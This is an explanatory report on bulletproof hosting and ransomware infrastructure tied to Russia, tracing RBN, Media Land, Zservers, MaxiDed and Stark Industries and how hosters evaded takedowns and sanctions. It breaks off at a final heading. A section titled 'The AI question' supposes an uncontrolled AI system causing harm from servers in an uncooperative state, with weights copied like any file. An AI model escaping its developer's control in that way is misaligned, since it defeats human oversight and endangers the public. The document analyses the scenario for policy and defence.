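# Russia as a haven for bulletproof hosting and ransomware infrastructure, and what it implies for a dangerous AI system

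## What is bulletproof hosting, and why does it matter for AI emergencies?

Bulletproof hosting is the business of renting out servers or internet addresses while knowingly ignoring abuse complaints and legal requests about what customers do with them. Most customers are criminals, who use the servers to control malware, run phishing pages and underground shops, and extort companies whose data they have stolen. The threat-intelligence company Intel 471 dates the trade to the mid-2000s, when the Russian Business Network first drew worldwide attention to it (*A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge*, 2026). Russian firms have stayed prominent since then. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned one of them, Media Land, in November 2025.

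Russia rarely extradites its citizens, so other countries have spent about twenty years trying to stop harmful servers and their operators without its help. That history is relevant to the newer problem of how to deal with a dangerous AI system running on machines that the local government will not switch off.

### One attack, from search result to ransom

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files, usually by encrypting them, so that attackers can sell the victim the key. The DFIR Report's *From Bing Search to Ransomware* (2025) describes a typical case. In July 2025 a user searched Bing for network-management software and landed on a malicious website that criminals had pushed up the search results. The site's installer carried Bumblebee, a program that gives intruders their first access to a victim's system.

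Bumblebee then contacted two command-and-control servers, which criminals use to direct infected computers. About five hours later it loaded a second remote-control tool, as Cyber Security News reported in *Bing Search Poisoned to Deliver Bumblebee Malware for 'ManageEngine OpManager' Searches*. The intruders copied more than 75 GB of files and credentials to their own server in Ukraine. Roughly 44 hours after the first infection they launched the Akira ransomware, which also deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps on each machine, according to a fuller account by Jake, Dino and colleagues for The DFIR Report.

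Most gangs steal a victim's data before encrypting it, so that they can also threaten to publish it. Team Cymru's *Ransomware Incident Response* (2026) drew on more than 20 investigations, mostly at small and medium-sized British firms, and found gangs moving the data with ordinary file-transfer programs such as Rclone and FileZilla. The gang and the victim negotiate on a page that the ransomware's makers often supply. If the victim refuses to pay, the gang publishes the files on a leak site, typically on Tor, an anonymity network that hides a server's location. Victims who pay do so in cryptocurrency, which the criminals split into smaller sums and pass through several exchanges before converting it to ordinary money. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency explain in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023) that some of those exchanges are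 complicit.

Cutting off the command-and-control server may stop a ransomware attack if it happens before the files are locked. Doing so later won't recover the files, although a gang that loses its leak site or negotiation page loses some of its leverage. In the Akira case, there were less than two days to act, too little time for a formal legal request from one state to another.

### Botnets and ransomware-as-a-service

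Ransomware attackers often buy access to their victims' networks. One source is a botnet, a large number of infected computers controlled by a single operator. The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) describes a recent example. Gootloader spread partly through hijacked WordPress sites and infected at least 25,000 computers from 2018 onwards. Its operators used the botnet to infect more machines and sold access to those machines to ransomware actors. The department counts at least 44 American ransomware victims and about $28.8 million in losses. Other sellers, called initial access brokers, buy stolen passwords in bulk, test which ones open a corporate network, and resell the ones that work for thousands of dollars each.

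The ransomware usually comes from yet another business. In ransomware-as-a-service, a core group supplies the malware and the sites, and affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. Each affiliate uses a web portal to generate a version of the malware with its own encryption keys. The NCSC reports that the core group's share was about 45% for a time but had fallen by 2023 as more groups competed for affiliates. The core group may not know whom its affiliates have attacked. For example, when an affiliate of the LockBit group attacked Royal Mail, LockBit at first denied responsibility. Some groups keep more of the work in-house. Conti, for instance, seems to have paid most of its operators a salary plus commission.

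Because so many people are involved, arresting one affiliate or retiring one brand of malware changes little. Hosting is among the few things nearly all of them need, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *"Bulletproof" hosting providers* (2025) says a single provider can serve hundreds of criminals.

### The layers that keep a server reachable

A server stays online only while several separate parties keep doing their jobs.

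| Layer | What it is | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | The data centre that houses the machine | Its owner, the electricity supplier, or local police |
| Machine | The physical computer, or a rented slice of one | The machine's owner, or police who seize it |
| Hoster | The company or person that rents the server to the customer | The hoster, by ending the lease |
| Address range | A block of internet addresses, which an autonomous system (a network with its own number) announces to other networks | The network that announces it; the registry that allocated it can also withdraw the registration, within its rules |
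| Upstream provider | The larger network through which the hoster's traffic reaches the rest of the internet | The upstream provider, by ending the connection |
| Domain name | The readable name that leads visitors to the address | The company or registry that manages the name, often under a court order |

A government that refuses to help has final authority over the building and the machine, and over the hoster if it is a local firm. It may have no authority over the other services the server depends on. RIPE NCC, the IP address registry for Europe, Russia and the Middle East, is in Amsterdam, and upstream providers and domain registries can be anywhere.

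Seizing the building is the most thorough method. In September 2019, 600 armed police took over a former NATO bunker in Germany that housed the hoster CyberBunker. *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021) traced three address ranges to the hoster, each under a separate autonomous system. Upstream providers can cut off a hoster, but the paper found no sign that they had done so here between June 2013 and the raid, even though the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus had publicly linked one of the networks to criminals.

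Other networks can also refuse traffic from a suspect autonomous system by filtering on its network number. But a hoster can request a new number from a registry, receive it within two to five business days and move the same addresses to it, according to *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies. Filters that rely on the old number then miss the traffic.

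Seizing a domain is quick, but it takes away only the hoster's web address. In October 2026 a US court let the FBI take virtualine.net, the site where a hoster trading as Virtualine sold its services. Virtualine's servers were still running, and the US Department of Justice's announcement, *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), noted that it was still hosting a customer's site that had drawn a complaint about sexual images of children.

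Removing the operator may not stop the machines either. Alexander Volosovik, whom Intel 471 identifies as the man behind Media Land, ran a fast-flux service, in which a customer's domain name pointed to a rotating set of relay machines. The relays were spread over 19 hosting companies, so losing any one of them caused little disruption. In April 2026, with a criminal case against him under way in Moscow, his service faltered and a leading crime forum banned him. Intel 471 had counted 2,240 customer domains that month. By June, 1,439 were still active, and 1,156 of those still led to his known infrastructure. Intel 471 describes this as about 80% survival, counting only the domains that were still active. Measured against the April list, survival was just over half, which is still high for a service whose owner had disappeared. Intel 471 could not tell whether someone else was maintaining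 the servers or they were running unattended.

### Bulletproof, negligent and censorship-resistant hosts

In their guidance, CISA and its partner agencies use the term "bulletproof hosting" only for providers that "knowingly and intentionally" market and lease infrastructure to cybercriminals. Virtualine clearly fits. It advertised on crime forums and told one user in 2024 that its servers were open to "all illegal/black hat activities" with two exceptions. By 2026 it was selling a protection plan. If police sent an official request about a customer, Virtualine would move that customer to another shell company and switch the server back on.

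Bulletproof hosters can't deliver all that their name implies, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre calls the term "pure marketing". The best inside evidence comes from MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica whose servers Dutch and Thai police seized in 2018. Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues (2019) analyzed seven years of its records in *Platforms in Everything*. MaxiDed owned no autonomous system or address range. It ran a marketplace where merchants resold servers from 394 legitimate companies, and each offer listed the kinds of abuse allowed. Customers paid in advance, took short leases and treated the servers as disposable. If a legitimate company noticed the abuse and shut down a server, the customer bore the loss and rented another.

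The business was also surprisingly small, with revenue of $3.4 million over the seven years and profits of well under $280,000. An older kind of hoster, like CyberBunker, needs a country that will leave it alone because it keeps its own machines and refuses to turn them off. A reseller like MaxiDed depends less on a haven because it survives by replacing machines cheaply, and those machines can be almost anywhere.

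Many ordinary hosts also carry criminal material, mostly because they do not look for it. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of shared hosting providers, found that they monitor their systems mainly to keep them running, and that only a minority actively check the security of what customers run. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) observed that heavily abused hosts often sell very cheap servers, which attract dishonest customers as well as honest ones. Cloudflare, a large and legitimate company, ranked among the ten most abused providers for malware, spam, phishing and botnet control. A raw count of abuse therefore reflects a host's size and prices much more than its intentions.

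A host's response to a specific complaint is a better way to tell whether it is negligent or bulletproof. A negligent host will usually act once someone shows it the evidence, but a bulletproof one will not. The two can still be hard to tell apart from outside, because some bulletproof providers demand a lot of paperwork before they consider a takedown request, which looks much like caution.

Hosts that resist censorship also refuse takedown demands, but they do so to protect speech, such as a banned newspaper or a forum that mainstream companies have dropped. Such a host can still comply when a court shows that a customer is stealing passwords or holding a hospital's files to ransom. What a host keeps online is better evidence of which kind it is than its slogans. CyberBunker promised to host anything except child pornography and material related to terrorism, and a campaigner for free expression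 might have written much the same. The drug shops in the German indictment and the botnet servers that investigators found afterwards are better evidence of what kind of host it was. The distinction is even harder to draw across a hostile border, because a government that receives a foreign complaint can always call it censorship.

### Havens for people, machines and money

When people describe Russia as a haven for cybercriminals, they may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

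The most familiar claim about Russia as a haven is that suspects can live there with little risk of facing a foreign court. Three Russians from St Petersburg, including Volosovik, face US charges over Media Land. In the Ukrainian news report *US Accuses Russian "Bulletproof" Web Hosts of Cyberattacks*, Dmytro Sizov (2026) judges their arrest unlikely because Russia is known for shielding its citizens from extradition. But police have caught other prominent suspects when they travelled to countries that cooperate with the United States.

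Criminals who are out of reach themselves may still keep their servers where police can seize them. All 14 servers that police took down in the Gootloader operation of November 2026 were in the Netherlands, according to the Dutch police account reported in *Denmark Hits a Ransomware Network* (Teige, 2026). *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) lists two further Dutch seizures: 127 servers of Zservers, a hoster that allegedly supported LockBit, and 800 servers in an investigation of infrastructure linked to Stark Industries, a company under EU sanctions for allegedly enabling Russian cyber operations.

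Criminals also need a haven for their money, in the form of exchanges and payment services that don't check where it comes from. The US Treasury sanctioned one such exchange, SUEX, and Virtualine labelled its bitcoin payment option "NO-AML", meaning no anti-money-laundering checks. This kind of haven depends less on geography. Noroozian and colleagues found that MaxiDed's payment channels had been a weak point until it moved towards cryptocurrency.

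### The AI question

Suppose that an AI system is causing serious harm, or is about to, that its developer can no longer stop it, and that it runs on servers in a state that will not switch them off. If the hosting record is a guide, requests to that state would fail or come too late, and a local hoster would keep the machines running. Other countries would have to target what they can reach, such as foreign upstream providers, domain names, payments, and any machines in cooperative countries. Such pressure has disrupted many criminal services, but Intel 471 finds that customers tend to move to a new provider. This pattern may not carry over to AI, for at least two reasons. First, ransomware gangs use small, cheap servers that they can replace quickly, whereas a large AI model needs specialised chips and a great deal of power, even though its weights (the numbers that make up the trained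 model) can be copied as easily as any other file. Second, the criminals in this record mostly hurt foreigners, which makes them easy for a government to ignore, whereas an AI system that nobody controls might also harm the country that hosts it.

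## How have Russian hosters kept criminal customers online since 2006?

The first notorious Russian hosters ran their own networks and ignored complaints. Defenders could find them easily because so much abuse came from one place, and some defenders learned to judge whole networks by reputation. Noroozian and colleagues describe how hosters adapted by renting servers from legitimate companies and reselling them, so that the abuse mixed with ordinary traffic. Some hosters still run their own networks, and some combine the two approaches.

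### The Russian Business Network

The Russian Business Network (RBN) operated from St Petersburg and was well established by 2006. *Shadowy Russian Firm Seen as Conduit for Cybercrime* (Krebs, 2007) reported that it hosted sites for child pornography, spam and identity theft. Security experts blamed groups using its machines for about half of the phishing in 2006. One of those groups stole about $150 million from bank accounts that year, according to the security firm VeriSign.

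RBN had no registered company and no website. Customers reached it through instant messages or obscure Russian-language forums, and had to prove they were not undercover investigators, usually by showing they were already stealing people's data. RBN also had scouts who looked for clients online, according to ASIS's *Russian Cybercrooks Adopt Lower Profile* (2008). Customers who passed the check could rent a dedicated site for about $600 a month, roughly ten times the normal price.

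For that price, customers could keep their servers in one place. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks malware, ran samples in a test environment during 2007 and recorded which networks they contacted. The foundation's *AS40989 RBN AS RBusiness Network* (2008) ranked RBN tenth of 1,447 networks by the number of different samples that contacted it. Other criminals' control servers regularly moved between providers, but one password-stealing program apparently reported to the same RBN machine for about nine months. RBN never acted on the takedown notices Shadowserver sent it.

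RBN denied the accusations. A spokesman calling himself Jaret told Wired that they rested on "guesswork". The company also attacked its critics, accusing Spamhaus of strong-arming innocent internet providers and VeriSign of spreading misinformation to justify its own security contracts (Singel, 2007, *Controversial Russian Web Hoster Says Critics Are Rogue, Greedy Xenophobe*).

Alexander Gostev of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, gave Krebs a more useful explanation of why the police had not acted. He said RBN was legally "clean" because it only sold hosting, while its customers committed the crimes. The customers also tended to attack foreigners. Russian police could not open an investigation without a complaint from a victim, and nobody had filed one.

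On 6 November 2007, less than a month after Krebs's articles, RBN's main networks disappeared from the internet. Several of its main upstream providers had cut it off, according to The Washington Post's *Most sophisticated cyber criminal networks* (2007), and RBN gave up most of its addresses. Shadowserver, with some embarrassment, credited the press coverage. Specialists had long known about RBN, and Shadowserver had considered exposing it but held back when other researchers objected.

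RBN's customers had somewhere else to go. Virus Bulletin's *Russian Business Network leaves Russia* (2007) reported three days later that RBN had apparently moved its services to other countries. A week after that, Spamhaus' *RBN as Chinese as Caviar & Borscht* (2007) described new address blocks that were registered under Chinese company names but connected through the same upstream network as the old ones. If Spamhaus was right, part of the move existed only in the registration records. David Bizeul's study, as summarised in ITPro Today's *What Is the Russian Business Network?*, found that RBN had also surrounded itself with hosting companies, internet providers and telecom operations, which gave it more than a single network to fall back on.

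Danny McPherson of the security firm Arbor Networks had predicted something like this, telling Krebs that blocking a bad network only moves the problem. But an administrator at one company said that spam and infections among its customers fell sharply after it stopped accepting RBN's traffic.

### Volosovik and Media Land

Alexander Volosovik has lasted much longer than RBN did. Krebs's news site, KrebsOnSecurity (2019), first came across him in 2010 under the name Yalishanda, which is "Alexander" in Mandarin. He had made little effort to hide. He registered a website in his own name, and he sent a scan of his passport to a Russian payment company when he applied for it to process sales of counterfeit designer watches. The company's email records, which later leaked, show that he was born in Ukraine. He lived in Beijing and then Vladivostok before moving to St Petersburg in about 2018.

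In a 2011 forum advertisement, Volosovik allowed customers to host spyware, code for breaking into computers, and Zeus, a program that steals banking passwords. He set prices according to the content. He banned pornography and outgoing email spam, the latter probably because spam soon puts a server's address on blocklists. By 2017 researchers from Cisco and Intel 471 ranked him in the top tier of bulletproof hosters worldwide. Over 90 days that year, they saw his servers hosting sites tied to Zeus, a similar program called Dridex, and several ransomware operations.

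Unlike RBN, Volosovik set up an ordinary company, Media Land. Russian business records date it to 2015, according to Lyngaas's CNN article *US indicts Russians alleged to be at center of major cybercrime network*. Having a registered company may have protected him. KrebsOnSecurity argues that a hoster in Russia is even safer if he registers a company and files the required reports.

Volosovik ran Media Land, advertised it on crime forums and supplied servers to ransomware gangs, according to the U.S. Treasury's *United States, Australia, and United Kingdom Sanction Russian Cybercrime Infrastructure Supporting Ransomware*. He also fixed technical problems for the gangs and for people who knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Kirill Zatolokin collected payments and dealt with other criminals. Yulia Pankova handled Volosovik's finances and helped with legal matters. Media Land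 wholly owned two subsidiaries, Media Land Technology and Data Center Kirishi, and customers often used its servers alongside those of a sister company, ML Cloud.

The Treasury names the ransomware groups LockBit, BlackSuit and Play as customers. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* adds Black Basta and Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime group. Neither agency published its evidence with the announcement. Intel 471, a private firm that has followed Volosovik for years, separately ties his infrastructure to Dridex and various ransomware campaigns, which supports the general picture.

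The most detailed accusations come from a US indictment that an Ohio grand jury returned in December 2024. Prosecutors unsealed it on 14 July 2026, about seven years after the investigation began. It charges Volosovik, Zatolokin, Pankova, Media Land and ML Cloud with wire fraud and with conspiring to commit computer fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* summarises the allegations that criminals used the companies' servers to infect victims with ransomware and extort them, run illegal marketplaces, and launch phishing and password-guessing attacks.

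Prosecutors count 42 victims in 21 US states and more than $62 million in losses. *Three Russian Nationals Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, lists banks, schools, hospitals, government bodies and media companies among the victims. It also mentions victims in Britain, Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United Arab Emirates. Forty-two is a small number for a hoster with such prolific customers. The indictment may cover only the attacks that investigators could trace to these companies' servers, in which case its figures are a poor guide to the total harm. The $62 million also measures victims' losses rather than Media Land's earnings.

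In the indictment, prosecutors treat Media Land's criminal customers as its co-conspirators, which makes the hoster a participant in their crimes. This differs from the view of hosters' responsibility that Gostev described in 2007. To win, the prosecutors would have to prove that the defendants knew what the servers were for, so the forum advertisements and the technical help that Volosovik allegedly gave would be important evidence. No court has tested any of this, and the defendants are presumed innocent. CNN asked Media Land and the Russian embassy in Washington for comment, but its report included no reply from either.

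### Zservers and a complaint from Lebanon

Zservers, a smaller hoster in the Siberian city of Barnaul, provides better evidence of what a hoster knew. The Record's *Russian bulletproof hosting service Zservers sanctioned by US for LockBit coordination* reports, from the US sanctions case, that a Lebanese organisation complained to Zservers that someone was using a Zservers address in a ransomware attack. Alexander Mishin, an administrator, replied that Zservers had cut the address off, then told a colleague to give the attacker a new one.

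US officials say that LockBit affiliates often leased addresses from Zservers. Canadian police found that a LockBit affiliate whose home they raided in 2022 had been using Zservers, and the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic said it had confirmed a link between Zservers and the gang. Australia's government also accuses Zservers of supplying infrastructure criminals used to hold and release data stolen from the health insurer Medibank, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network* identifies a British front company, XHOST Internet Solutions LP, and six employees.

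### Shells, resellers and disposable servers

Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting* divides bulletproof hosters by whether they hack their machines, lease them for short periods, or run their own data centre. Owning the machines gives a hoster the most control, but it also gives police or upstream providers a clear target. Most of the methods below make the target harder to identify or its loss less damaging.

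Shell companies separate a hoster's name from its equipment. Aeza Group, another St Petersburg hoster, allegedly served the BianLian ransomware gang and several password-stealing programs, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*. After the United States sanctioned Aeza in July 2025, it began using a British company, Hypercore, and moved its internet addresses there, the U.S. Department of the Treasury says. It used firms in Serbia and Uzbekistan to set up equipment not publicly linked to Aeza, and an associate helped arrange new payment methods. A supplier that checked its new customer against a sanctions list would have found nothing until governments added the new names that November.

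Resellers create distance in a similar way. When a hoster rents a server from a legitimate company and resells it, the company may know only the first buyer. Noroozian and colleagues sampled MaxiDed's servers at 22 reputable suppliers and found that public registration records named an intermediate customer in only 24% of cases and never named MaxiDed. Complaints about those servers would therefore have counted against the supplier, whose many honest customers made the abuse look small.

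Blocklists often identify a server by its address, so hosters can get around them by changing the address. Zservers did this by hand for a single attacker, while Volosovik's fast-flux service did it continuously for thousands of domains. Criminals have also moved from physical machines to disposable virtual servers. Intel 471 says customers can hide these servers among a cloud company's legitimate users and reroute traffic quickly after a seizure.

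Ignoring complaints is the oldest method, and hosters have found ways to profit from it. MaxiDed suspended one customer's server after complaints and offered to restore it for a $300 "abuse fee". When a supplier blocked another customer's address, MaxiDed gave him a new one. He then admitted to running a botnet's control server and a tool for flooding websites, and MaxiDed reinstalled his software.

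### What MaxiDed's accounts show about the money

MaxiDed was not a Russian company, although a quarter of its paying customers chose Russian as their language. Its records are useful here because no comparable records from Media Land or RBN have become public. Dutch investigators rebuilt MaxiDed's administrative system from the seized servers and let Noroozian and colleagues study the database and source code. The records covered 66,886 orders and 64,602 financial transactions.

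The researchers first checked whether MaxiDed's administrators had falsified the records. Police had tapped one of its servers for more than two years, and the intercepted data was consistent with the database. A sample of wholesale prices matched those on the suppliers' websites. But only 17 of 31 payments recorded over ten days through WebMoney, an online payment service, matched the data police had obtained, although that data covered just one account.

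MaxiDed took 20% of each sale made by 14 outside merchants, whose existence it hid from customers. Two of them supplied 89% of the offers that allowed abuse. Competition kept prices down:

| Median monthly price | No abuse allowed | Abuse allowed | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated server | $95 | $146 | 54% |
| Virtual server | $25 | $35 | 40% |

That is far below the tenfold markup that VeriSign reported for RBN. The riskiest packages, which let customers forge the source address of their traffic for uses such as flooding attacks, had a median price 3.5 times that of packages with no abuse allowed. Supply exceeded demand, and customers bought only about a fifth of the abuse-tolerant packages on offer.

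Suppliers' complaints did little to deter those buyers. In every risk category, fewer than a quarter of servers went down before their leases ended. Customers doing the riskiest things typically rented for a month at a time, and when a supplier cut them off early, they lost a median of six days. The blocklists the researchers checked had caught only a small part of the abuse.

MaxiDed's profit peaked at about $278,000 in 2013 and then shrank. The company lost about $306,000 in 2017 and another $185,000 in the first months of 2018, and these figures don't include the cost of staff, offices and equipment. But its owners also had a file-sharing service, DepFile, which was a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile ran on MaxiDed's servers, left about $399,000 in bills unpaid, and made about $4.4 million in profit.

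Noroozian and colleagues found few good ways to disrupt MaxiDed. Fifteen suppliers hosted half of the abuse-tolerant servers it sold, but its merchants could turn to hundreds of others. Removing the two main merchants would have hurt the business, although nobody outside the company could identify them. Payment companies were losing influence as customers switched to cryptocurrency. The remaining options were to take down the whole platform, which is difficult to repeat, or to raise its costs. The researchers argue that because margins were so thin, even a small increase might make such a business unsustainable.

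The argument about costs is plausible for a reseller that depends on its hosting income, but MaxiDed is a poor example because it lost money for well over a year before the police arrived and still kept going, presumably because DepFile was so profitable. A hoster whose owners have another source of income could survive a lot of pressure, and so might one that charges more. KrebsOnSecurity describes Volosovik's services as "pricey", and a firm with wealthy ransomware gangs as customers could probably pass higher costs on to them.

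### The market in 2026

For years a few established hosters dominated the trade. Intel 471 lists Volosovik, Mykhaylo Rytikov (whost on forums), and a hoster known as ccweb. Ukrainian police reportedly arrested Rytikov in July 2019. KrebsOnSecurity doubted at the time that he would ever face justice, because suspects in Ukraine had often returned to work after a raid. Seven years later Intel 471 still counted him among the leading providers.

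That older group was in decline by August 2026. Volosovik's service had faltered in April, when he was under house arrest in Moscow, and regular customers were leaving. The hoster ccweb changed its infrastructure in mid-2025 and then went private. Intel 471 knew of no police action against ccweb and could not explain the decision, but thought pressure on other hosters might have contributed.

Smaller providers such as MoreneHost, BEARHOST and AnonHost have taken some of the business, leaving a more fragmented market. Intel 471 concludes that police action has changed who sells bulletproof hosting without reducing demand for it. Customers probably face more risk now, since a new hoster has no long record of reliability and may turn out to be a fraud or a police operation. Investigators gain less from each closure, because closing a small provider inconveniences fewer criminals than closing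 a large one.

The older providers may also have declined less than it seems. Companies like Intel 471 get much of their information from crime forums, so a hoster that stops advertising there is harder to follow. In July 2026, three months after Volosovik's service faltered, the FBI's Brett Leatherman told Lyngaas that Media Land was probably "still shielding criminal activity".

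## How much of the infrastructure stands in Russia?

Many criminal servers described as "Russian" are in other countries, but Russians run or rent them. Media Land, for example, is based in St Petersburg, where its owner and his two co-defendants live, but the US Department of Justice alleges that its infrastructure also operated from China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States.

A hosting business has at least four locations, and each can be in a different country: where the operator lives, where the company is registered, where the servers are, and where the upstream provider has its offices and equipment. A court usually has power only over people, companies and machines on its own territory, so any answer to whether a host is in Russia has to cover all four.

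### Stark Industries before the sanctions

Iurie and Ivan Neculiti, two Moldovan brothers, registered Stark Industries Solutions in Britain on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to *One Step Ahead* (2025), an analysis by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, Stark was mainly a brand for reselling servers from the brothers' existing firm, PQ.Hosting. The brothers also had companies in Moldova and Russia.

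Stark soon became a base for NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods websites with traffic until they go offline. Recorded Future also found FIN7, a financially motivated hacking gang, on Stark's servers. The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026) cites reports that Stark hosted sites for Doppelgänger, a Russian disinformation campaign.

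According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the network connected to the wider internet mainly through PQ.Hosting and MIRhosting, a Dutch company run by Andrey Nesterenko, who was born in Russia and lives in the Netherlands. So a network that European governments treated as a Russian weapon had Moldovan owners, a British registration and a Dutch upstream provider.

### How Stark changed hands

The European Union sanctioned Stark and both brothers on 20 May 2025, which made it an offence to supply them with money or services from inside the EU. By then the network was already changing hands. Recorded Future pieced together most of the moves from the public records of RIPE NCC, the address registry:

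| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 April 2025 | Most of Stark's Russian address blocks move to UFO Hosting, a new company in Moscow |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports the planned sanctions from a leaked EU document |
| 13 May | A new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus, appears in the registry |
| 16 May | PQ Hosting Plus holds Stark's main network number |
| 20 May | The EU announces the sanctions |
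| 29 May | PQ.Hosting renames itself THE.Hosting, and address blocks start moving to WorkTitans, a Dutch company |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has a network number of its own |

The leak gave the brothers twelve days' warning of the sanctions, but it can't explain the April transfers. Recorded Future thinks the brothers probably expected the sanctions before the press reported on them.

WorkTitans was an odd buyer because it presented itself as a recruitment firm, yet the vacancy search on its website didn't work. The registry accounts behind WorkTitans, UFO Hosting and PQ Hosting Plus all used the same email address, which Recorded Future attributes to Dmitrii Miasnikov, a Russian network operator. This is good evidence that the same person handled the paperwork for all three, but weaker evidence of common ownership, since a hosting firm linked to Miasnikov sells registry services to other companies.

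KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) traced WorkTitans to Youssef Zinad, who had used a MIRhosting email address. Nesterenko had earlier described Zinad as part of MIRhosting's legal team. On this account, the brothers lost one of Stark's two connections, and the people behind the other took over the business.

The EU had not sanctioned MIRhosting, and it may not have sanctioned PQ.Hosting either. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the EU did sanction PQ.Hosting, but Recorded Future, which reproduces the entries from the sanctions list, says the EU mentioned the company several times without listing it. Recorded Future is probably right, and it suggests that the omission helped the network survive.

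Only a small part of Stark went to Moscow. In May 2025 UFO Hosting announced 21 address blocks, all labelled as Russian, and every block registered in its own name had come from Stark. Recorded Future describes this as a transfer of Stark's existing Russian infrastructure, so it seems that mostly the ownership records changed and few machines, if any, crossed a border. As the sanctions approached, the brothers split off the Russian part rather than trying to move the whole business to Russia, and most of the rest went to a company inside the EU.

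### The Dutch raids and the denials

On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the sanctions, the Dutch financial-crime agency FIOD arrested Zinad and Nesterenko. FIOD did not name them, but journalists did. Investigators searched three businesses and two data centres, in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk, and seized more than 800 servers. KrebsOnSecurity reproduced a message telling THE.Hosting's customers that their data was permanently lost.

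More servers went offline on 2 June, when the data-centre company nLighten switched off racks without warning. CNews' *Европа нанесла удар по российским хостинг-провайдерам и VPN* (2026), citing the newspaper Kommersant, reported that this affected several Russian hosting firms and VPN services. Russian businesses not publicly accused of any part in the attacks evidently also kept servers in the Netherlands.

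The two men are suspected of breaking sanctions law. According to Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation*, FIOD believes that WorkTitans acted as a front for the sanctioned parties and that a second Dutch firm kept its servers connected. This should be easier to prove than the American case against Media Land, because Dutch prosecutors have to show that the companies supplied someone on the sanctions list, while the American charges require proof that a hoster knowingly took part in its customers' crimes.

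Nesterenko denies wrongdoing. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the change to THE.Hosting "was not intended to evade sanctions" and that the hardware and customers had passed to WorkTitans before the sanctions. He also says he stopped serving the brothers once the sanctions took effect. The registry first lists WorkTitans as a holder of these addresses on 28 May, eight days after the sanctions. But it tracks addresses, not hardware or contracts, so his account could still be true. A sale between 8 and 20 May would also fit his account, though by then the plan to sanction the brothers was public. Zinad has never answered KrebsOnSecurity's questions.

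In its defence, MIRhosting said in a public statement summarised by The Record that it gave WorkTitans only physical space, power and connectivity through a third party's data centre, and had no access to the customer's data. Many legitimate companies could say the same about a bad customer.

The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reviewed data in which WorkTitans and MIRhosting were the most-used networks in attacks on Danish government bodies during the week of Denmark's local elections in November 2025. MIRhosting disputed this with its own traffic records in *The November 2025 Danish election attacks*. It counted 4,468 flooding incidents that October and November, all aimed at addresses on its network and none leaving it, according to The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026).

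Both claims could be partly right. MIRhosting's monitoring looked for surges in traffic, so it could have missed a server that helped run a flooding attack without sending much traffic itself, for instance by giving other computers a list of targets. The figures come from MIRhosting, which is itself under suspicion, although it has offered the full data to the authorities. As of June 2026, no court had convicted the company or Nesterenko of anything.

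### What kept running after the seizure

ELLIO, a security company, runs decoy systems that record who tries to break into them, and it had been logging the WorkTitans network for more than a year. ELLIO's *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning* reports that about 20 addresses on the network probed the decoys on the day of the raid, 28 the next day and 32 the day after. Its analysts had expected the attempts to stop on the day of the raid.

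On 26 May ELLIO checked the live routing tables, which list the paths networks offer for each block of addresses, and found that WorkTitans was still announcing 484 blocks. About a third of the ranges ELLIO had seen in use over the previous 90 days had disappeared, and none had returned under another network number, so ELLIO concluded that the operation had shrunk but not moved. Twenty or thirty addresses a day is a small sample, so these figures show that the network was still running but not how much of its capacity survived. ELLIO also thinks that at least some of the probing came from a customer unconnected to NoName057(16).

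One likely reason the network stayed online after losing 800 servers is that it had machines outside the Netherlands. Recorded Future listed the 21 IP address blocks that WorkTitans was announcing in August 2025, and their country labels were Latvia, Portugal, and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Such labels can be wrong, but they suggest that a Dutch raid would have missed part of the network.

WorkTitans probably had upstream providers besides MIRhosting, although KrebsOnSecurity wrote that it reached the internet solely through MIRhosting. Soon after the arrests, MIRhosting said it had paused its services to WorkTitans, but the addresses were still reachable on 26 May. Either the pause did not cover connectivity or another provider was carrying the traffic. The registry entry WorkTitans filed in June 2025 supports the second explanation, since it lists ten networks with which WorkTitans planned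 to exchange traffic. But these entries record an operator's plans and don't always match the connections in use.

### The data centre at Kirishi

Media Land's subsidiary Data Center Kirishi is closer to the popular idea of a Russian haven. Judging by its name, its building is in Kirishi, a town in the region around St Petersburg. If so, the owner, the company and the machines are all in Russia, where foreign police could not enter the building as Dutch investigators did at Dronten.

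Very little is public about what the data centre houses. The United States sanctioned it in November 2025, but according to The Record, the American indictment of Media Land does not mention it. The omission may mean little, because the grand jury returned the indictment almost a year before the sanctions. Still, it leaves open how large the site is and whether anyone who attacked the 42 victims used it.

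Media Land apparently had its own data centre in Russia, but according to the US Department of Justice it also used infrastructure in four other countries. Hosting only in Russia, where foreign police can't enter the building, evidently didn't meet all its business needs.

### What the counts show

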